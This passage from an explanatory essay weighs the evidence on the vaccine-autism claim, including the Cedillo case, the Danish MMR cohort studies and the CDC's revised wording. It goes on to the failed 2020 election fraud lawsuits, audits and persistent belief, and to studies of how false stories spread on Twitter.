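The virus was the crucial step. In 2002 a Dublin laboratory, Unigenetics, had reported finding measles virus in a sample of Michelle's intestine. In the final appeal ruling, *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, Dyk (2010) describes the laboratory as an unaccredited business set up to support British lawsuits against vaccine makers. Hastings, the special master in her case, rejected its result for three main reasons. The laboratory had never published the genetic sequences that would have confirmed its finding. Other laboratories could not reproduce its work. And a team led by D'Souza had shown that the laboratory's test could mistake human genetic material for measles virus, so a positive result did not show that the virus was there.

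Researchers tested the virus theory again the year after the Cedillo hearing. Hornig, Briese and colleagues looked for measles virus in intestinal tissue from children with autism and bowel disease. Their results, published as *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy* (2008), did not confirm the earlier reports.

The Cedillos' one real complaint about the hearing was that the government filed reports by Stephen Bustin only four days before it began. Vaccine makers had hired Bustin, a molecular biologist, to examine Unigenetics' equipment and notebooks. His reports had been under seal in Britain, and the family's lawyers never got the notebooks. Hastings admitted Bustin's evidence but wrote that he would have rejected the laboratory's results even without it. That answer is convincing, since none of his three main reasons depended on Bustin's evidence.

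In February 2009 the special masters rejected all three claims. Hastings wrote that the evidence was "overwhelmingly contrary" to the family's theory. The appeal judges upheld his decision in August 2010, but they could overturn his findings only if those were arbitrary, so they did not decide the science afresh. Lawyers who defend drug companies accepted in the Drug and Device Law Blog's *Federal Circuit Again Affirms Rejection* (2010) that the appeal ruling turned on the facts of one case and did not reject every theory linking vaccines and autism. In March 2010 a special master also rejected claims based on thimerosal alone, finding no "scientifically sound theory" behind them, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds decision finding no link between vaccines and autism* (2010).

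The failure of these claims is some evidence against the theory itself. The vaccine court required the families to show only a little over a 50% probability that a vaccine was to blame, the rules favoured them, and they had six expert witnesses and a three-week hearing. On Hastings's account, the evidence never came near that standard. The claims therefore did not fail because of the impossible level of proof that people sometimes suggest science demands before it will blame a vaccine.

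### The large studies

The best evidence on MMR comes from studies that follow whole populations. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) used Danish national registers to follow 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010. By August 2013, 6,517 of them had an autism diagnosis.

Hviid and colleagues compared the rate of autism diagnosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated children. They reported a hazard ratio, which is the rate in vaccinated children divided by the rate in unvaccinated children, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. After they adjusted for age, sex, other vaccines, autistic siblings and other risk factors, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. If researchers repeated an unbiased study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

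Other work agrees. *Further Evidence of MMR Vaccine Safety* (2019), an editorial on the Danish results, cites a pooled analysis of five cohort studies, with 1,256,407 children, and five case-control studies, with 9,920. The odds ratio was 0.84, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.01. (For a fairly uncommon condition, an odds ratio means nearly the same as a hazard ratio.)

These studies observed families' choices and did not assign children to groups at random, so the results could be biased. Parents who already see signs of autism, or who have an older autistic child, may decide against the vaccine. Autism would then be more common among unvaccinated children for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, which could hide a small harm. Hviid and colleagues adjusted for autistic siblings but did not examine individual medical charts. They also found no increase in autism after vaccination when they looked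 separately at children with autistic siblings and children with other risk factors, and diagnoses did not cluster in the period after vaccination. Bias would have to hide the harm in all of these analyses.

More recent research has shifted from MMR to aluminium salts, which manufacturers add to several infant vaccines to strengthen the immune response. In 2025 Danish researchers published a cohort study of about 1.2 million children and found no increase in developmental disorders with greater exposure to aluminium. In the United States, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, promised to identify the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August 2026 his multimillion-dollar project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. People who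 expected to find a link have so far reported none, which is mild evidence against it, though the evidence would be stronger if they had worked in the open.

### What a study can and cannot exclude

The Danish interval excludes a great deal. The table compares it with several possible effects of MMR, assuming that bias is not a problem.

| If MMR in truth... | True hazard ratio | Inside the interval of 0.85 to 1.02? |
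|---|---|---|
| doubled the rate of autism | 2.00 | No |
| raised it by 10% | 1.10 | No |
| raised it by 1% | 1.01 | Yes |
| had no effect | 1.00 | Yes |
| lowered it by 10% | 0.90 | Yes |
| lowered it by 30% | 0.70 | No |

At the top of the interval, MMR would cause about 2% of the autism among vaccinated children. In Denmark that would have meant two to three extra diagnoses a year per 100,000 children. An effect of that size could not explain the large rise in autism diagnoses.

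No study can shrink the interval to a single point. Its width falls with the square root of the number of children, so halving it takes four times as many. If the true ratio is exactly 1, a study like the Danish one but with 66 million children would still leave an interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.01. If 1 child in 10,000 had an unknown weakness and became autistic because of the vaccine, these extra cases would raise the ratio to only 1.01, because about 1 in 100 of the Danish children had an autism diagnosis. The Danish study could not detect an increase that small, and the study of 66 million might not either.

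The statement "studies have not ruled out that MMR causes autism" is true, and it will remain true whatever anyone discovers. Studies have also not ruled out that MMR *prevents* autism. The estimates in fact lean slightly towards prevention, though bias or chance is a better explanation. Because the first statement would be true whether the vaccine was harmful, harmless or mildly protective, it can't help a parent tell which it is.

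### The CDC's case for its new wording

The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. Below it, the agency argues that this statement "is not an evidence-based claim". As its legal reason, it cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that what they publish is accurate and objective.

The agency's best argument concerns vaccines other than MMR. The old slogan "Vaccines do not cause autism" covers all vaccines, but researchers have studied some much less than others, and for those it went further than the direct evidence. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Government reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion.

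But evidence that is "inadequate to accept or reject" a link leaves that link as likely as it was before, and the reasons for suspecting these vaccines were never strong. The CDC cites a correlation between the number of infant vaccines and the rise in autism since the 1980s. Many other things have risen over that period and so also correlate with autism, including doctors' readiness to diagnose it. The CDC also doesn't discuss the research on thimerosal, which several of these infant vaccines used to contain. A 2004 Institute of Medicine report found no link between thimerosal-containing vaccines and autism.

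The argument about MMR is much weaker. The CDC concedes that official reviews found no association with autism, with a high strength of evidence. It objects that the studies were only observational, that many took place in countries with different vaccine schedules, and that they could have missed vulnerable subgroups. Observational studies can mislead, but a vaccine that caused much autism should produce an association in some of them, and Hviid and colleagues checked the most obvious subgroup, children with autistic siblings.

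The agency is also far less strict with evidence on the other side. It sets aside the main result of the Danish aluminium study in favour of a supplementary figure, in which each extra milligram of aluminium went with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born from 2007 to 2018. Researchers who make 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰). The CDC notes that another of the higher rates it picked out showed no steady rise with dose. The Asperger's finding may deserve a follow-up study, but it is also observational and Danish, so anyone who accepts it can't consistently dismiss the MMR studies on those grounds.

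The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies rejected the new wording, replying that decades of research in several countries had found no link. Their reply is right about MMR and thimerosal but omits the gaps in the evidence on some other vaccines. A more accurate page could have said that large studies found no increase in autism after MMR and made even a small increase unlikely, and that researchers have tested some other infant vaccines less directly.

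### Who has to prove what

In the vaccine court, the families had to show that vaccines probably caused autism. The CDC's wording shifts the burden of proof to anyone who denies the link, and raises the standard from more likely than not to complete certainty. Because no one can meet that standard, whoever bears the burden will always lose.

There is some merit in placing the burden of proof on those who say vaccines are safe. Governments recommend vaccines for healthy children, and regulators rightly expect a manufacturer to show that its product is safe before selling it. To meet that standard, the benefits must clearly outweigh the known and likely risks. Regulators don't require proof that no child could ever be harmed, which no medicine could provide.

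The standard should also depend on how likely and how serious the harm from each mistake is, as it does in court. A few children may suffer if officials wrongly reassure parents about a tiny risk, but more will go without protection against measles, which can kill, if officials wrongly alarm parents. Saying that a risk is "not ruled out" doesn't indicate how likely or how serious either harm is.

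### From a web page to an executive order

US policy on childhood vaccines changed repeatedly over the following months. In December 2025 President Trump told the health department to compare American recommendations with those of similar countries. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, and instead recommended them for high-risk groups or left the decision to individual parents and doctors. Medical organisations led by the American Academy of Pediatrics challenged the change in court.

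On March 16, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service, he held that the CDC had probably broken the law by bypassing its vaccine advisory committee without a sufficient explanation. He did not have to decide whether the vaccines were safe or whether they caused autism. He also blocked Kennedy's appointment of 13 committee members. The government appealed only that part of the ruling, and the appeal judges heard arguments on October 6, 2026. The committee had not met since March, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026).

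Trump signed an executive order on August 10, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It recommends immunising all children against 11 diseases, including measles, mumps and rubella. It calls for replacing MMR with three separate injections once they are available, and for giving each vaccine at a separate medical visit where possible. It also advises states to reconsider which vaccines they require for school.

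Wakefield was already calling for separate injections in 1998. No manufacturer sells them in the United States, and Merck, which makes an MMR vaccine, has said that developing them could take up to ten years, according to AONL's *President’s Executive Order seeks to overhaul childhood vaccines*. The combined vaccine is to stay available in the meantime. The American Academy of Pediatrics objected that delaying or skipping injections is risky. Three visits also give parents more chances to miss one and leave children unprotected for longer.

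The order relies on comparisons with other countries and does not contain the word "autism." In public, however, Trump blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, Seitz and Armour reported, and the White House did not answer their questions about what research he relied on. Because the order leaves out the president's stated reason, its official justification can't be tested against the evidence on autism.

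KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) judged that the order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, because courts had blocked similar actions and states were increasingly setting their own policies. Kennedy has not retreated. PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026) reported that on September 17 he gave the main speech at a conference of an anti-vaccine group he once chaired. He praised Wakefield there for "courageously" raising questions, according to *RFK Jr.'s Secretive Autism Crusade Endangers People With Autism* (2026) by Defend Public Health, a campaign group that opposes him.

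### How many people believe it

In a 2024 Gallup poll, 13% of American adults said that vaccines cause autism, 36% said they do not, and 51% were unsure. The poll predates the CDC's new wording, so it can't show what effect that wording had, though the wording seems well suited to keeping people unsure.

Belief in a link is much more common among parents of autistic children. The CDC says that about half of those surveyed think vaccines played a role. The agency presents this as a reason for more research, and it is a good reason to take the parents' question seriously. But it is weak evidence of a link, because many parents would notice signs of autism soon after a vaccination even if vaccines didn't cause it.

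Much of the belief probably comes from timing and from parents' wish to know why their child is autistic. Signs of autism often become noticeable around the age when children receive routine vaccines, and doctors can seldom name a cause. Distrust of officials and drug companies makes the usual reassurances less effective, and repetition and online sharing keep the claim familiar.

Giving parents the facts does not always make them more willing to vaccinate. In 2014 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents a passage explaining that studies had found no link between MMR and autism. Fewer of those parents then believed in the link, but the ones most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Some parents can evidently give up the claim about autism and still distrust the vaccine. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*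 reused the passage to test whether such an exercise could help. Self-affirmation exercises ask people to reflect on values that matter to them, on the theory that people who feel secure are less defensive about unwelcome facts. Among parents with negative attitudes to vaccines, the exercise did not increase the intention to vaccinate and may have reduced it.

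## The 2020 US election: fraud claims that failed in court and kept their believers

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election has survived dozens of court defeats, much as the belief that vaccines cause autism survived a defeat in the vaccine court. Joe Biden beat President Donald Trump by 306 electoral votes to 232, winning several states narrowly, and Trump has insisted ever since that he won. Reuters (2026) and the pollster Ipsos surveyed Americans in April 2026 and found that 63% of Republicans believed the election had been stolen from Trump.

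### How the lawsuits ended

Trump and his supporters filed 64 lawsuits over the results in six closely contested states. *Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) examines every one. Eight conservatives wrote the report, including two former Republican senators and three former federal judges, so they had no partisan reason to favour Biden.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs withdrew the case before a hearing on the merits | 14 |
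| Judge dismissed the case before a hearing on the merits | 20 |
| Case had a hearing on the merits and failed | 29 |
| Case had a hearing on the merits and succeeded | 1 |

The one success, in Pennsylvania, involved far too few votes to change the result.

Trump's supporters often object that judges threw the lawsuits out on technicalities without looking at the evidence, which fairly describes some of the 20 early dismissals. In one Arizona case, *Burk v. Ducey*, a voter alleged widespread fraud. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether there was fraud, because the voter had sued too late and lacked standing, or a legal right to bring the claim, since she had not shown that she was registered to vote.

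The objection fails for the other 44 cases. Plaintiffs withdrew 14 of them, including an Arizona suit, dropped within four days, which alleged that voters had never requested 214,526 of the mail ballots in the state's records. The plaintiffs had little time before the result became final, but Biden had won Arizona by only 10,457 votes, so anyone who could prove the allegation had a strong reason to ask for a hearing.

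Courts heard the remaining 30 cases on the merits. In *Ward v. Jackson*, an Arizona judge held a trial on whether officials had checked the signatures on mail ballots carefully enough, and found no evidence that anyone but the voters had signed. In Wisconsin, a federal judge appointed by Trump wrote that Trump had been given the chance to make his case and had "lost on the merits".

The Epoch Times, a newspaper sympathetic to Trump, reported in 2021 that he had won two-thirds of the cases that judges decided on the merits. PolitiFact found that the newspaper's list went back to March 2020 and included suits that Trump's campaign had not brought or that had little to do with the presidential election.

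The court losses are good evidence that the plaintiffs had no proof, but they are not independent of one another. One Arizona plaintiff sued over rejected ballots, withdrew the case, sued again and lost, which accounts for two of the 64 cases. Several other suits repeated the same claims about voting machines. People who reject the fraud claims therefore exaggerate too when they treat the tally as more than 60 separate refutations.

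### What lawyers said in public and in court

A lawyer who alleges fraud in a federal court faces stricter rules than someone who alleges it at a press conference. She must describe the alleged fraud in detail. By signing the complaint, she also certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation, and a judge can penalise her if she had no good reason to think so. A federal judge in Michigan penalised Sidney Powell and several other lawyers over one of the election suits, although an appeal court later reversed part of the order.

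In Pennsylvania, Trump called the election fraudulent, but Danforth and colleagues found that his lawyers never made that charge in court. On November 17, 2020, his lawyer Rudy Giuliani told a federal judge there, "This is not a fraud case." Two days later, Giuliani told reporters in Washington that fraud had been centrally planned and carried out across several states. When the Pennsylvania case was appealed, Judge Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee, wrote that charges of unfairness "require specific allegations and then proof" and that the court had neither.

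A lawyer may have tactical reasons not to allege fraud, since it is hard to prove. Giuliani's team argued instead that counties had treated voters unequally, which did not require proof of fraud. But proof of fraud on the scale Trump described would have been by far their strongest argument.

The claims in an Arizona case, *Trump v. Hobbs*, also shrank in court. The campaign had publicly claimed that poll workers deprived thousands of Trump voters of their votes by overriding error messages from the counting machines. In court, its lawyer said that he was not alleging fraud or a stolen election. The larger claim failed during a six-hour hearing, which left only a small number of overvotes (ballots marked for too many candidates) in dispute. The judge dismissed the case because there were too few of these ballots to change the outcome.

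The campaign had used a website to collect affidavits, or written statements under oath, for that case. Its lawyer admitted that some of the submissions were false and said his team had removed the ones it could disprove. The judge refused to accept the rest as evidence, because failing to disprove a statement does not make it reliable.

### Why a thousand affidavits can be weak evidence

Trump's allies often pointed to the number of affidavits, because it seems unlikely that so many people would swear to something untrue. Most of the signers could have been telling the truth about what they saw and still have misunderstood it. A poll watcher who sees workers bring in boxes of ballots late at night may not know that the boxes were due at that hour.

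Professional reviewers made this kind of mistake too. Cyber Ninjas, a firm that Arizona's Republican senators hired to review the vote in Maricopa County, reported that voters had returned 74,000 more early ballots than they had requested. According to Danforth and colleagues, the firm had misread the county's records. When a voter fixes a missing or doubtful signature, officials may scan the same envelope again, and Cyber Ninjas counted each scan as a separate ballot.

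The number of affidavits matters only in comparison with the number one would expect without fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 million people in the disputed states voted, counted ballots or watched the count. If 1 in 10,000 of them honestly misread something as fraud and would swear to it, there are 2,000 potential affidavits in an election with no fraud. If there was also a large fraud and another 100 people saw it, the total rises to 2,100. A campaign that wants 1,000 affidavits can find them in either case.

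The extra 100 is uninformative because nobody knows the exact rate of misunderstanding. If it was 1 in 5,000, an honest election would produce 4,000 potential affidavits, and if it was 1 in 20,000, only 1,000. That difference of 3,000 is far larger than the 100 added by the fraud.

| Kind of statement (invented figures) | Expected without fraud | Expected with fraud | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something looked suspicious | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1.05 |
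| A named voter or ballot was fraudulent, and records confirm it | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| The witness took part, and the details check out | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

A single statement of the last kind would be better evidence than all of those in the first row.

Multiplying the ratios for the first row would give an absurd result because it leaves out the millions of people who saw nothing suspicious. The product, 1.05 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, has 43 digits and would make fraud seem certain, even though 2,000 is exactly the number of statements expected without fraud. A campaign that asks only for reports of fraud also leaves out the people who saw nothing suspicious.

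Many of the statements also had common sources, so they were not independent evidence. Powell filed similar suits in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin, and some statements appeared in more than one suit. In the Arizona suit, *Bowyer v. Ducey*, the plaintiffs attached some 300 pages. The judge called these "only impressive for their volume" and wrote that they relied largely on anonymous witnesses, hearsay and irrelevant analysis of other elections.

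### The statistical claims

Other people looked for fraud in the results themselves. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, tested the best-known arguments of this type. According to the University of Chicago's *New Research Shows “No Evidence of Systemic Voter Fraud” in 2020 Election*, Eggers became interested after reading a paper in which the economist John Lott claimed to have found signs of fraud in the absentee vote. Most people who made these arguments pointed to a feature of the result that they said would be very unlikely in a fair election, and concluded that the election was not fair. In each case, Eggers and colleagues found that the supposed anomaly either had not occurred or would not be unusual in a fair election.

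Some people who claimed fraud pointed to the "bellwether counties", nineteen counties that had voted for the winner in every presidential election from 1980 to 2016. Eighteen of them chose Trump in 2020, so these people doubted that Biden could have won.

These counties' record is less impressive than it sounds. The United States has about 3,100 counties. If each had a 60% chance of matching the winner in any one election, independently of its results in other elections, about 19 would match all ten winners by luck (3,100 × 0.6¹⁰). Those 19 would be no better than other counties at predicting the next winner, and we would expect about 11 of them to match the winner in 2020.

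Only one of the nineteen bellwether counties voted for the winner in 2020, which would be very surprising if the counties voted independently. But they all had a larger share of white voters without degrees than the country as a whole, and Trump did well with that group in both 2016 and 2020. The eighteen wrong predictions are therefore closer to one event than to eighteen separate ones. Such counties would probably have chosen Trump whether he won or lost nationally, so their votes are very weak evidence about fraud, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

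Another argument was that Biden did better in counties that used voting machines made by Dominion Voting Systems. *No evidence for systematic voter fraud* argues that a modest advantage of that kind could come from chance or from other differences between counties that chose Dominion and those that didn't.

Texas relied on a third argument when it asked the US Supreme Court to intervene in December 2020. It claimed that, given Trump's early lead in four states, Biden's chance of winning all four was less than 1 in a quadrillion (a one followed by fifteen zeros). The calculation assumed that the votes counted early and late were random samples of the same voters. That assumption was false, because Democrats were far more likely to vote by mail and several states counted most of their mail ballots later. If a state first counts 3 million in-person votes, 60% of them for Trump, and then 2 million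 mail votes, 70% of them for Biden, Trump leads by 600,000 after the first count and loses by 200,000. The tiny probability shows only that the assumption was wrong, and the difference in mail voting explains why without any fraud.

Claims about illegal voters often come from matching the names of people who voted with a national database of people who have changed address. Researchers then report the matches as illegal votes. But a student or soldier may have her mail forwarded to another state and still be entitled to vote at home. Grimmer's *In the voter fraud debate, be wary of junk science* adds that election officials notify voters before removing them from the rolls and let them correct mistakes, whereas researchers who accuse them of voting illegally give them no such chance.

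### What recounts and audits can settle

The lawsuits mostly showed that Trump's side had not proved its case, but recounts can disprove a claim. If machines had switched votes from Trump to Biden, the paper ballots would not match the machine totals. Georgia counted all five million of its ballots by hand, and Biden still won. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of audits in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states. The average error was a few thousandths of a percent, and the errors did not favour either candidate.

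Officials have to investigate voter by voter whether the people who cast ballots were entitled to vote, because a recount cannot show this. In Arizona, they found 182 possible cases of fraud that deserved review, and four had led to charges by July 2021, according to Danforth and colleagues. Even if all 182 had been illegal votes for Biden, they would have been less than 2% of his margin in the state.

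Danforth and colleagues go too far when they say that fraud did not change the result "in even a single precinct". Some precincts are tiny, and the group itself accepts that some fraud goes undetected. Its main conclusion, that fraud didn't decide the result in any state, doesn't depend on this claim.

### The federal investigation since January 2026

On January 28, 2026, a year after Trump returned to office, FBI agents searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, and seized the 2020 ballots. The warrant was not a finding of fraud, because a judge can authorise a search on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires.

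In July the FBI asked its field offices for 260 more staff to check about 708 records each, according to AJC's *FBI directs hundreds of analysts to its probe* (2026). That would be about 184,000 checks. The FBI also fired two analysts who had raised concerns that the investigation had little evidence, according to sources cited in CBS News' *FBI fires 2 analysts who raised concerns about Fulton County* (2026).

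That same month, federal judge Billy Ray blocked a Justice Department demand for the names and personal details of thousands of Fulton County election workers. Ray, whom Trump had nominated, wrote that the records would not help to bring a charge, "at least not any viable charge" (Groves, 2026, *Trump-nominated judge halts DOJ demand for identities of 2020 election workers*). The department has appealed.

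Trump also gave a televised speech about election security in July and declassified documents to support it. CBS News' *In primetime speech, Trump revisits disputed claims about election security* (2026) reported that he offered no new evidence of fraud. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) reported that the documents said election systems "would be difficult to manipulate".

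The investigation was still going on in late November. Agents interviewed Richard Barron, who ran Fulton County's elections in 2020, and he said afterwards that they seemed to be looking for "a record-keeping error" (Mock, 2026, *Trump’s FBI is still probing Fulton County’s 2020 election results*). Barron has an obvious interest in playing down the allegations, and Democracy Docket, which quoted him, is a news site founded by a Democratic lawyer. A few days later a judge ordered the county to give Georgia's State Election Board a digital copy of the seized records, some of which the board had sought for more than two years (PBS News, 2026, *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records*).

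If the FBI proves that large numbers of ballots were fraudulent, that would be important new evidence. If it finds nothing, that will count against the claim more than an ordinary audit that found nothing, because the government now has the ballots, the staff and a strong political motive to find fraud. The FBI has not announced any such proof so far, but this is weaker evidence against the claim, since investigators often keep their findings secret until they bring charges.

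### What each party's voters believe

In a poll taken soon after the election and quoted by Election Law Blog, about seven in ten Republicans said Biden had not won legitimately, while more than nine in ten Democrats said he had. For *Donald Trump and the Lie*, Arceneaux and Truex (2022) collected more than 20,000 survey responses between late October 2020 and late January 2021. The share of Republicans and independents who believed the election was fraudulent barely changed, although Trump's side was losing in court for most of that time.

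Five years later, the figures still depended on the question:

- In February 2026, 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that Trump had received more votes than Biden in 2020.
- In April, 63% told Reuters and Ipsos that the election was stolen, compared with 21% of independents and 9% of Democrats.
- In June, 50% called it "rigged" in YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026). Among those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement the figure was 66%, and among other Republicans 32%.

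The percentages probably fall because the questions were worded differently rather than because people changed their minds, since Reuters described its own figure as largely unchanged in recent years.

Republicans' trust in elections generally has changed much more. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) gives these shares of Republicans who had confidence in the vote count:

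| Election | Who won | Republicans confident in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 presidential | Biden | 22% |
| 2024 presidential | Trump | more than 80% |
| 2026 midterms | Democrats | 52% |

Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) reports a similar jump in a survey that questioned the same 6,175 adults repeatedly. The share of Trump's supporters who said American elections were fair rose from 28% before the 2024 election to 55% after he won. Among supporters of his opponent, Kamala Harris, it fell from 82% to 74%. In the few weeks between the two rounds, nobody had learned anything new about how officials count votes.

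### Whether respondents mean what they say

Some people may tell a pollster that the election was stolen just to show support for Trump. *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024) tested this in several ways. Some respondents were urged to answer honestly. Others could express related feelings separately, so they would not need to use the fraud question to do it. Some could also bet on related predictions about the future, where insincere answers could cost them money.

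The researchers also used a list experiment, which lets people report a view without revealing that they personally hold it. People in one group see a list of, say, four statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus the statement about fraud. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of the second group must agree with the fraud statement.

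By all these methods, nearly everyone who said that fraud had decided the election seemed to believe it, but only about half were confident. The others found it plausible without being deeply convinced, and believed it in roughly the weak sense in which a racegoer believes that the favourite will win. A headline that two-thirds of Republicans believe the election was stolen therefore makes them sound surer than they are.

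A separate survey asked the same Americans questions eight times during and after the campaign, including about political stories that the researchers had made up. Most respondents did not claim to believe the invented stories, according to Northwestern University's *New study on election misinformation by CCPP director Erik Nisbet*. This suggests that they were not simply endorsing whatever suited their party, although partisan bias did increase as election day approached.

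### Why the belief has lasted

Losing partly explains why people kept believing the fraud claims. In most countries, supporters of the losing side trust elections less, and Democrats have also doubted a loss. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, 38% of Democrats said that Harris had won more votes than Trump in 2024, although Trump had won the popular vote, Harris had conceded, and no leading Democrat had spent years claiming otherwise.

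Trump's statements probably explain much of the difference between that 38% and the 68% of Republicans who thought he had won more votes in 2020. *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* reports an experiment in which politicians' unsupported claims of fraud in the 2018 midterms lowered people's confidence in elections, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Corrections did little to restore it. Trump also alleged fraud before the 2016 election, which he won, but studies that followed the same voters over time found no measurable fall in his supporters' confidence. A leader's claims may be most persuasive when his supporters have just lost and want an explanation.

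Many voters were also ready to suspect fraud before Trump lost. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* (2021) compared national surveys from 2012 to 2020 and found that beliefs in election fraud were common, stable, and only occasionally related to party.

The overnight change in the vote count then seemed to confirm their suspicions. In a focus group for the SNF Agora Institute's *Understanding Evolving Republican Attitudes Towards Democracy*, one Republican recalled going to bed with Trump "up 80 million votes" and waking to find that he had "lost by a hundred million". Neither figure is possible, since Trump received about 74 million votes, but the memory of a sudden reversal is real. Surprise can explain why people suspected fraud that week, but it is a less convincing reason for believing in it six years later, long after journalists had explained the order of the count.

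News organisations had a financial reason to sustain the suspicion. Dominion sued Fox News for broadcasting claims that its machines had rigged the election. Dominion's lawyers obtained internal messages in which Fox hosts and executives dismissed those claims but worried about losing viewers to more pro-Trump channels. The host Tucker Carlson wrote to a colleague that Sidney Powell "is lying". In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false. He left a jury to decide whether Fox had known this or recklessly ignored it, which Dominion would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

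Fox settled for $787.5 million in April 2023, just before the trial was due to open. The settlement does not establish that Fox lied, since companies sometimes pay to avoid an embarrassing trial. The ruling that the claims were false is more informative, because Fox could have defeated the lawsuit by showing they were true, and it had the money, lawyers and access to Dominion's records to try. The messages show why Fox might broadcast claims it doubted, but not how many viewers the broadcasts convinced, since people who already believed in the fraud may have chosen channels that matched their views.

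Distrust of courts and officials makes all of these beliefs harder to change. PolitiFact quotes an Arizona woman who said she became more convinced of fraud because of "how vehemently they have said it wasn't". If she thinks officials would deny fraud whether or not it happened, their denials should not affect her opinion. Vehement denials would be evidence of fraud only if officials denied true accusations more vehemently than false ones. But honest officials who face a false accusation, and in many cases threats, also have good reason to deny it vehemently.

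Anyone who would count an audit that found fraud as evidence of fraud can't also count a clean audit as evidence of fraud. Suppose a voter thinks fraud is 60% likely, and thinks an audit has a 50% chance of exposing fraud if it happened and no chance of reporting it if it didn't. A clean audit should lower her estimate to about 43%. If she distrusts the auditors so much that she gives them only a 5% chance of exposing fraud, her estimate should still fall, but only to about 59%.

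That much distrust is hard to justify for the Cyber Ninjas review. Republicans who doubted the result chose the firm, and it had a strong incentive to find that Trump had won. Its report raised many questions about how officials had run the election, but its count of the Maricopa ballots gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer.

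## False stories on Twitter: how weak claims travel

A lawyer who alleges election fraud in court needs evidence, but anyone can repeat the allegation online without any. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared how true and false claims spread on Twitter (now X). The study covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is one original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. If ten people independently tweet the same rumour and nobody retweets them, that counts as ten cascades of size one.

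Vosoughi and colleagues relied on six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, to decide what was true. They searched for replies that linked to one of these sites, found the tweet each reply answered, and labelled its cascade true, false or mixed according to the site's verdict. The six organisations agreed on 95% to 98% of the verdicts.

True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the original tweeter's follower count, activity and account age. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so large audiences don't explain the difference. Automated accounts don't explain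 it either, because they sped up true and false stories about equally.

The study compared true and false claims that fact-checkers had chosen because somebody doubted them. It did not cover ordinary news that nobody bothers to check, so the common summary, "lies spread faster than the truth", is too broad. As a test, three students judged another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered, and the false ones again spread further. That makes it less likely that the fact-checkers' choices produced the result, but these cascades were also rumours. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* found that misleading articles spread through longer chains than mainstream news but had a smaller total audience. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours were shared more on average, though Vosoughi and colleagues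 thought it too small and too early to settle the matter.

### Larger cascades, similar shapes

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread in a different pattern, with longer chains of retweets and more people at each step. But larger cascades usually have longer chains, since a cascade of five retweets can't contain a chain of ten. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore paired each true cascade with a false one of the same size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, the pattern of retweets would barely help anyone tell them apart.

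The method can detect real differences in shape, since differences between tweets of videos, pictures, news and petitions remained after Juul and Ugander matched them. The main finding of 2018 also still holds, because false cascades were larger. Juul and Ugander's explanation is that true and false news spread in much the same way, but each person who sees a false story is more likely to pass it on.

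Data from Chile look similar. In *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), false content reached 3,000 Twitter users in two hours, while true content took six hours. The false cascades were clearly larger, but the differences in depth and breadth were small enough to be due to chance.

The reanalysis matters for efforts to slow false stories. In Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander said that restricting accounts with many followers, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains, would slow true and false news equally. To slow false stories in particular, a remedy has to make people less willing to pass them on.

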